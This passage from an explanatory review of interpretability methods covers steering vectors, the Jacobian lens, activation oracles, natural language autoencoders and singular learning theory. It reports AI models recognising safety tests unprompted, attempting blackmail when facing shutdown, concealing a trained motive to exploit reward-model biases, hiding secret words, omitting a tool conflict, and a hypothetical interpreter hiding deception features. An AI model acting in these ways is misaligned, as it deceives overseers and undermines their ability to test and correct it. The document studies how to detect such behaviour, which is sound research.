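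| Version | Claim about queries | Claim about keys | Claim about values | Product of the three | All three tested together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 36% | 35% |
| First revision | 76% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 62% |
| Second revision | 87% | 91% | 97% | 77% | 76% |
| Third revision | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| Fourth revision | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

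In this small model, multiplying the three separate scores predicts the combined score to within two percentage points every time. If errors compounded the same way across 50 claims that each scored 97%, the combined score would be about 22%, but nobody has shown that they do for so many claims or in a large network.

The third revision scored highest partly because it left several attention heads untouched. The fourth was more specific about three of those heads and scored five points lower. A vague explanation can therefore score higher than a precise one, and Chan and colleagues warn that an explanation can pass the test and still be wrong.

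### Proofs of performance

Causal scrubbing samples from a dataset, so it can miss rare failures, whereas a proof can cover every input. The simplest proof is to run the network on all possible inputs and count the correct answers, which is exact but quickly becomes impractical. A good explanation can shorten the proof by showing that many inputs need no separate check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

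Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copy what they attend to. A 40 thus gets about 41 times as much attention as a 37. Wherever the explanation left something out, the proof had to assume the worst:

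| Type of proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and guarantees almost the same accuracy, which is strong evidence that the explanation captures something real. With the third proof, gaps in the explanation meant that the researchers could no longer prove the networks were right 99.9% of the time, even though they still were.

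Small gaps become a serious problem in deeper networks. If K is the most that a layer can magnify an error, then

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer.

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and over 100 after ten. Real errors may partly cancel out, but a proof cannot assume they do without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason. They suggest researchers might have to settle for arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case guarantees.

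They also had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary with a single set of features for many layers. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful limits on the error within single layers of neurons, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. The strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at an average neuron. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and the trade-off looked similar in models across a thousandfold range of sizes. Less interaction between features should make the proofs tighter, but they remain far from useful for large models.

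*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs. The method relies on existing software for verifying neural networks, which is still limited in how well it handles state-of-the-art models.

### Explanations too long to read

One person would need about 23 working years to read 34 million labels of 20 words each at 250 words a minute. Nobody could learn how a network works that way, but people could use the labels as a reference and have an AI system find the relevant ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice when something is wrong. In its example, a family doctor using a medical AI needs a faithful account, in medical terms, of what led to one prediction. By this standard, the full account can be any length as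 long as the doctor gets the right part of it.

The doctor still depends on whatever selects and translates that part. If it leaves out the feature that caused a mistake, the explanation may be clear and convincing but won't help the doctor catch it. People rely on experts similarly, but they usually have some independent evidence of an expert's honesty and skill, whereas an AI interpreter is itself a large network that nobody fully understands.

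One response is to use a weaker interpreter that people have more reason to trust. In the November 2026 forum post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt writes that weaker models can interpret larger ones because different models learn similar representations. If so, developers could examine a new model with an older one they had tested thoroughly. However, in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the weakest interpreter described even tiny circuits much worse than the others did, so there is probably a limit to how weak a useful interpreter can be.

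People can also check a random sample of the interpreter's labels. If they examine 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all labels are wrong, but 1% of 34 million labels is still 340,000. Random checks are even less useful against an interpreter that deliberately hides something. If it mislabelled only the 100 features involved in deception, a sample of 300 would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of including any of them. The same problem affects models that put another network's activations directly into words.

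Tests that do not depend on the interpreter's honesty are more promising. *prospects for alignment automation interpretability case*, an optimistic forum post, predicts that automation will bring progress because programs can verify many interpretability results, but accepts that this may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. Compact proofs are the clearest case, since a simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. For large models, researchers can instead test the interpreter's predictions about interventions. An interpreter could pass those tests and still hide a behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody tried, so someone else should choose the inputs.

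## Reading the internal state as a whole

Several methods aim to interpret the whole activation vector at some point in a network, which avoids having to label millions of separate parts. The simplest methods reduce the vector to a score for one concept, and the newest describe it in sentences. None of them explains how the network computed the vector, but developers could still use a reliable reading to detect that a model has recognised a safety test or has a goal it does not mention.

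### Contrasting prompts

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, described a top-down approach that draws on cognitive neuroscience, and applied it to problems such as honesty and power-seeking. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, divides the work into reading a representation and using it to control the model.

In a simple version, researchers give the model pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as an instruction to answer honestly and one to answer dishonestly. They average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other to get a difference vector d. For any new activation x, they can then calculate

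score = x · d/|d|,

and they can steer the model by replacing x with

x + αd/|d|,

where α sets the strength. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and two pairs of prompts give these results:

| | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 6) | (2, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Pair 2 | (6, 2) | (2, −1) | (4, 3) |
| Average | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | (3, 4) |

The difference vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). The honest prompts score 7.2 and 5.2, and the dishonest ones score 2.0 and 0.4. The cutoff is 3.7, halfway between the two averages. A new activation of (3, 1) scores 2.6, which is below the cutoff and so on the dishonest side. Steering with α = 3 moves it to (4.8, 3.4), which scores 5.6.

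But suppose the first number also represents politeness. Steering raised it from 3 to 4.8, so the model would become more polite as well as more honest. The method can change honesty without changing other traits only if honesty has its own direction. The prompts also have to differ only in honesty, because the difference vector includes anything else that separates them, such as length or tone.

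A linear probe also reads an activation along one direction, but training chooses the direction that best separates labelled examples. The probe estimates the probability that a concept is present as 1/(1 + e^(−(w · x + b))), where x is the activation and w and b are learned. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use. Steering is a better test of use because it changes the activation and shows whether the output changes accordingly, but a large change can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

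Steering vectors are still in use. For an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, Anthropic researchers derived one by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched control prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering away from this direction made the model mention testing less often in the three evaluations where it had noticeably done so.

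Collecting the activations takes one run of the model per prompt, so the compute required grows only as fast as the compute needed to run the model. The bigger limitation is that each vector covers one concept, which the researcher has to choose in advance.

### The case for working from the top down

Dan Hendrycks (one of Zou's co-authors) and Laura Hiscott made a general case for such methods in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components are joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems through their large-scale properties. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They add that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers,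 so researchers may learn much less from individual components than from how those components are organised.

They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks arise. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte. If a kilobyte could capture the model's behaviour, a far simpler model should have been possible.

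This is a good argument against expecting a paragraph to explain a whole model, but it is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, which can be short even when the model is huge. For example, one sentence can explain why a written label could make CLIP misclassify an apple. The argument also applies to top-down methods. A steering vector for a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation is only 4,096 numbers long, so it must also leave out most of what determines the model's honesty in unusual cases.

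Meteorology supports the top-down view less than it seems to, because traditional weather models also use decomposition, only with larger parts. They ignore molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how each cell affects its neighbours. Whether a network has suitable larger parts is an empirical question, and calling the network a complex system does not answer it. The evidence from removing layers is also ambiguous. The components may lack distinct roles, or others may take over when some are missing, as the backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small do.

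OpenAI's researchers have correctly predicted a mistake from the bracket-counting circuit in their sparse model, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's May 2025 judgment that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" is now too harsh. But the model was small and its task was simple, and researchers auditing large commercial models have since turned to methods that read whole activations.

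### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, gives a ranked list of words for any activation, so the researcher does not have to choose a concept first. It improves on the logit lens, an older method that applies the network's last step to an activation from a middle layer, as if no layers remained. The logit lens works poorly in early layers because the remaining layers would still change how the information is represented. The Jacobian lens corrects for their average effect with a matrix

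J = average of ∂(final activation at position t′)/∂(activation in this layer at position t),

where t′ is t or any later position. Each of these derivatives is a matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian. It gives the effect of a small change in each number of the earlier activation on each number of the final one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, so J reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, and not just its use in one prompt. For an activation h, the lens calculates

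token scores = W · norm(Jh),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W is the matrix it uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the model's last step reads "web" from the first and "spider" from the second. If the layers before that step swap the two numbers, the logit lens reads an earlier activation of (2, 0) as "web". The Jacobian lens applies the swap before reading and correctly returns "spider".

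Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and it answered 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation alone, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

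The team defines the J-space as everything that can be made by adding up a few of the lens's directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations but matters far more for reasoning than that suggests. For 90 questions, the researchers built a direction for the hidden step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, against 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

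However, the model does a lot outside the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish with or without the swap.

Line breaking gave a similar result. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model was breaking lines, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not move the breaks. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear in the J-space, and swapping them changed its answer. Anthropic's researchers had already found the features that represent the character count, so decomposition revealed a mechanism that the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour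 might bypass the J-space in the same way.

The lens has still been informative in safety tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. In its reasoning, the model said the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, it said so in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though in most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Removing dozens of directions at every position may also have disturbed other processing, so 7% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real situation.

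The lens assumes that a concept has its own direction and that a single token can name it. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how they are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

Later versions address part of this problem. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also changes how the backward pass is run, using a method from another refinement, the R-lens. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed hidden steps more reliably than either of the other lenses.

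The most direct way to calculate J requires one backward pass for each number in the final activation, for every prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 numbers, that is about four million passes. Larger models need more passes, and each pass takes more compute. But researchers only have to calculate J once, and each reading then takes little more than one matrix multiplication. The method is also practical outside large companies, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains a small example on an open model.

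### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made their oracles from copies of the models they wanted to examine. A prompt for the oracle contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h:

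h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

The added vector is always as long as h, so only the direction of v matters. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then h has length 5 and the result is (3, 9).

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, a task that needs no labels and can use any text.

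The team also tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide information. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. For models that followed a disguised instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way, so they had learned something fairly general. An auditor could not rely on an oracle that misses the secret word four times out of five, but could test its answers as guesses.

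An oracle could reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that text, so good answers do not always show that it has read the model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this problem, called text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The secret-word test largely avoids it because the word is not in the text. The same paper finds weaknesses in the usual training data and proposes better conversations, text written by the examined model, activations from several layers, and a stronger injected signal.

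Oracles also give made-up answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10%. When they asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained their oracles on a single narrow dataset, so these results may overstate the problem, but any question contains material an oracle can use to build a plausible answer.

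Training an oracle took 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on one H200, a newer chip, for a model with 70 billion. Training time therefore grew roughly in proportion to the model's size. An oracle can combine the numbers in an activation in complicated ways, so it does not need each concept to have its own direction. But this flexibility also makes it hard to tell whether an answer was already in the activation or the oracle worked it out.

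### From an activation to text and back

To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, or at least the surrounding text. A natural language autoencoder needs neither for its main stage of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing ĥ. Training minimises the average of

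|h − ĥ|².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to small errors. To report the results, the team uses

variance explained = 1 − (average error)/(average error from always guessing the mean activation).

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives an error of 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

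This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and some early runs drifted into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets, and added a penalty to keep the descriptions readable. They also checked whether the descriptions hid information in a private code. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

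A more demanding check is to edit the description and predict how the model's output will change. In one example, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and adjusted related words, then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The verbaliser can read information that has no separate direction, but this check still relies on steering, which adds a direction to the model's activation.

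### Audits of Claude

The method's most convincing success involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the reply began, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

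In another case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question. The descriptions quickly provided a hypothesis, which a decompositional method then tested.

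The auditors also looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any token referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned a test, and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was under 1% in ordinary conversations.

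Counting a response if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test makes false alarms more likely. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would be false alarms. The rates of 16% and 26% are well above this. They also changed in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from recognising tests, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but it does not show how confident the model was. It can also miss cases, as in the blackmail test, where it detected fewer signs of recognition than the model's written reasoning contained.

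Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden motivation. Its trainers had taught it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. They had also taught it to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motivation behind the odd behaviours. With a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without an autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

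This is a large relative improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The autoencoder helped it connect the behaviours to their cause but did not help it find more of them. The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the motivation, but reward models never appeared in the output of one for a layer two-thirds of the way through. When the agent could search the part of the training data that described the biases, it did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder did not help.

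Gurnee and colleagues found traces of the same kind of motivation with less effort by using the Jacobian lens. In another model trained this way, they saw "reward" or "bias" among the lens's top 25 words at the start of replies, even to unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden motivation. But the researchers knew which words to look for, whereas the agent had to find the answer on its own.

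### Invented details

Descriptions from these autoencoders often contain false claims. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. For instance, a description might identify the historical period a text concerns but name a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so they look for recurring themes and give little weight to single details.

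These figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check and could be wrong just as often.

The forum post also tests whether training for reconstruction corrects false descriptions. Its authors trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false:

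| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two ended up with almost the same reconstruction score, although one of them wrote almost nothing true. Training removed material that was useless for reconstruction. In one test, every summary included an added sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and it disappeared within 100 training steps. But false statements can survive if they carry enough information about the activation. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder that described only the end of the text reached 0.67. As with sparse autoencoders, a good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that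 the description is right.

The experiment used a small, older model and little training data, and the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. The problem may also be partly fixable. Another forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, reports that adding a reward for factual accuracy made the descriptions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model more truthful without losing the information needed for reconstruction. But this reward checks only for exact matches with the text, so it cannot correct false claims about reasoning.

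Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to describe its own hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even though mechanistic methods can detect the trigger.

The compute required is another obstacle, and it grows with the model because training involves two copies of it. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Each reading also takes substantial compute. Describing the internal state at every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at 500 tokens per description, would mean generating five million tokens, and the researchers consider transcripts much longer than that impractical to cover. Auditors of long transcripts therefore have to choose which passages to read, and they could miss a warning sign in the rest.

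## Explaining by overall structure and by training

A network's activations show what it represents at one moment, but not how it came to work that way. Singular learning theory addresses this question through training, by analysing which of many possible solutions the data favour. Topological explanation instead derives a system's behaviour from a mathematical property of its whole pattern of connections. Neither approach requires identifying what each part does. Methods based on training have produced useful results on models with billions of parameters, mostly about when a model changed and which data changed it. Topological explanation has so far contributed little to understanding what a trained network has learned.

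### Explaining an epidemic by its contacts

Rathkopf's example of a system with no separable parts, an epidemic, also shows how a topological explanation works. Suppose that people in two towns have four contacts each on average. In the first town everyone has exactly four, while in the second 90% of people have two and 10% have 22. If people's contacts are otherwise random, and an infected person passes the disease to each contact with probability T, a standard result of network science says that early in the outbreak

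new infections per case = T × (average of k² − average of k) / (average of k),

where k is a person's number of contacts. The formula contains k² because people with many contacts are both more likely to catch the disease and able to pass it to more people.

With T = 0.2, each case leads to 0.6 new cases in the first town and 2.4 in the second. The outbreak dies out in the first town and can become an epidemic in the second, although the disease and the average number of contacts are the same. This explanation does not mention any individual, and it would still hold if two people traded all their contacts.

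According to the philosopher Daniel Kostić, a topological explanation has to meet roughly three conditions. First, the system must actually have the mathematical property and show the behaviour. Second, the behaviour must depend on the property, so that a different pattern of connections would have led to a different outcome. Third, citing the property must answer the question being asked. The uneven spread of contacts explains why the second town had an epidemic, but not why a particular resident fell ill.

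Some philosophers think such explanations are mechanistic after all. Carl Craver has argued that a network model explains something only if its nodes and links stand for real parts and interactions, in which case it describes how a mechanism is organised. He also points out that the mathematics allows inference in both directions. We can infer facts about people's contacts from the course of an epidemic, but the epidemic does not explain why they have those contacts. Kostić relies partly on the third condition to rule out such reversed explanations.

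Craver's view fits the epidemic well, since its links are real meetings between people. But even if the explanation is mechanistic, it does not divide the town into parts with separate roles, so such explanations could still work where decomposition fails.

### The wiring of a transformer

Rabiza considers topological explanation promising for networks that are too complex to decompose, but gives no example of one explained this way. The clearest results concern how engineers should wire a network before training it. In 2020, Jiaxuan You and colleagues trained networks with many wiring patterns. Accuracy varied fairly smoothly with how often a unit's neighbours were also linked to each other and with the average number of steps between two units.

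This approach is hard to apply to a finished transformer, because a transformer's wiring is the same whatever it has learned. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) represents Pythia-1B, a small open language model, as a graph. The nodes are the model's 128 attention heads, its 16 blocks of neurons, its input and its output, and each node has a link to every node in a later layer. The roughly 10,000 links are identical at all 154 saved points in training, from random weights to the finished model, so their pattern cannot explain an ability that the model acquired during training.

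Researchers could instead weight each link by how strongly one component affects another, and look for properties of the weighted graph. To show that a property explains the model's behaviour, they would have to change it while keeping the total strength of the links the same, then check that the behaviour changed as predicted. This might work for general questions, such as how much damage a model can survive. It is much less likely to explain why a model believes a particular falsehood, because many models with the same overall pattern could have learned different facts.

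### Measuring a network's freedom to vary

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that a network's weights can often change without affecting its outputs. For example, if a neuron replaces negative values with zero, doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the outputs unchanged. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much freedom of this kind a network has near its trained weights. A lower λ means more freedom.

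To define it, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the trained network's. As ε gets smaller,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the approximation leaves out a logarithmic factor. Suppose a network has only two weights, which differ from their trained values by u and v. If the extra loss is u² + v², the settings within the limit form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the extra loss is (u + v)², the weights can change freely as long as the changes cancel. The settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc 100-fold but the strip only tenfold.

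If a network has d weights and its loss rises with the square of the change in every direction, λ is d/2, so each direction contributes ½. A direction contributes only ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power of the change, and nothing if the loss stays the same. In this sense λ measures effective complexity. A network with a billion weights can have a low λ if most changes to them don't affect the loss.

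### When a more complex solution wins

The theory applies to a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as it receives data. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use Watanabe's approximation for the free energy of a solution. In outline,

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n,

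where n is the number of training examples and log is the natural logarithm. The probability of a solution is proportional to e^(−free energy), so the learner favours the one with the lowest free energy.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 50 and a complex one has λ = 100, but the simple one's loss is higher by 0.001. The simple solution pays a penalty of 0.001n for its less accurate predictions, and the complex one pays 50 log n for its extra complexity:

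| Training examples | Penalty for higher loss | Penalty for extra complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Simple |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | Nearly equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | Complex |

The switch is sudden. At 660,000 examples the simple solution is about 22,000 times as probable as the complex one, but at 680,000 the complex one is about 5,000 times as probable as the simple one. The approximation omits some smaller terms. If these terms differed by 10 between the two solutions, the switch would come about 11,000 examples earlier or later.

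This could explain why a network suddenly gains an ability after a long period of little change. It also bears on how a network will generalise. *Patterning* (2026) points out that when several solutions have equal losses, λ determines which algorithm the learner favours. But someone has to identify the possible solutions before the formula can compare them, and the formula doesn't describe what each would do on a new input.

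Real training also differs from Bayesian learning because it follows one path through the possible weights instead of considering all of them. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which small autoencoders went through similar sudden transitions under both kinds of learning, but they say the general connection is not yet understood.

Even for a Bayesian learner, the approximation may be poor. It becomes exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and the forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that with finite data the errors could grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters. The theory also counts a direction as free only if it is exactly free. Suppose the extra loss is u² + 0.000001v², with v between −1 and 1. Strictly, λ is 1. But with 100,000 examples, we can only distinguish losses that differ by about 0.00001, so v appears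 to be free and λ looks like ½. Real networks may have many nearly free directions, and a theory of the infinite limit can be wrong about all of them.

### Stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether λ reveals anything about real training by following its estimated value in a transformer with about three million parameters. They treated each plateau in λ as a boundary between stages, then measured what the model could do and what its attention heads were doing:

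| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began using token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Strengthened the heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads |
| After 17,000 | None found |

Training runs with other random starting points had similar stages. The match is encouraging because the researchers found the boundaries without telling the method what to look for. However, λ showed only that something had changed. The researchers had to examine individual attention heads, a decompositional method, to learn what it was. They also chose which abilities to measure, so they may have missed other changes.

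In an even smaller transformer, which the team trained to infer a linear rule from examples, λ fell between 40,000 and 320,000 steps. Over the same period, the model's predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. This result could matter more for safety than the previous one, because a developer who watched only the average loss would have seen steady progress. The free energy formula allows λ to fall while the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues say nobody has a full theory of such stages.

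### Estimates for larger models

Researchers can't measure a volume in billions of dimensions directly. They let the weights wander randomly near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point, and then calculate

estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss of the trained network),

where nβ sets how strongly the random walk favours low loss. The more freedom the network has, the less its loss rises.

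Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, did this for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest took about three and a half hours on an H200 chip, so computing power is not the main obstacle. As a check, they also rounded each model's weights to a limited set of values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number increased almost exactly in line with λ (R² of at least 0.98, with some points left out of the fit). This is weaker support than it appears, because both quantities rose steadily during training, and two unrelated measures that did so could also fit closely.

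The sizes of the estimates are harder to believe, because they were in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. According to the theory, storing a model accurately enough to keep the extra loss below ε takes roughly λ log₂(1/ε) bits. With λ = 300 and ε = 0.001, that is about 3,000 bits, so a language model would fit in less than 400 bytes. Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistic values among the serious problems with current practice. Another problem is that the estimates depend on nβ, which in theory should cancel out. They therefore compare estimates only within a single model, using the same settings throughout training. They also note that some of the mathematical guarantees for the random walk do not hold for all neural networks.

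These problems may arise partly because the random walk moves the weights too far from their starting point. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means the loss rose by 3.3 on average. This rise divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 28, which is a large change from the original model. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B the standard random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size. A stronger pull towards the starting point kept the predictions intact, but the estimate then depended only on the pull.

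Researchers can check the method on networks simple enough to calculate λ exactly, as in *From Global to Local* (2025). But for typical solutions, this calculation becomes the main bottleneck as networks grow, and exact theory is still far from covering language models. For networks with just three layers, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper limits on λ at solutions where an earlier formula does not directly apply.

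### A comparison with a known circuit

Ji and colleagues carried out the most direct test of whether such measurements reflect what a language model is doing. They had Pythia-1B predict the right closing bracket in nested strings, and intervened on the model to identify a circuit of 26 components. When they removed the information that part of this circuit writes about which brackets are still open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same amount of random information hardly affected accuracy.

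They then estimated λ for each of the model's 144 components, using a different kind of random sampling. Components with higher values tended to have larger effects when removed (rank correlation 0.64). For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. The team had not identified a circuit for natural text, which may involve different components. Even so, the drop makes it doubtful that λ could replace interventions on ordinary tasks.

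The researchers also kept the weights within a region where the model's predictions barely changed, and compared λ with ordinary curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises for small changes. At one setting, effects beyond curvature typically changed the estimate there by about 0.03%. The number of directions that counted as constrained kept growing as the researchers measured more finely, and they found no natural point at which to stop counting. In this model, then, singular learning theory added little to simpler, decades-old measures of curvature.

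These measurements assign a value to each component, so they no longer treat the network as a whole. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) likewise measures how individual attention heads respond to 780,000 samples of text. Researchers trying to explain a network by its training often divide it into parts too, because they learn so little from a single number for the whole network.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

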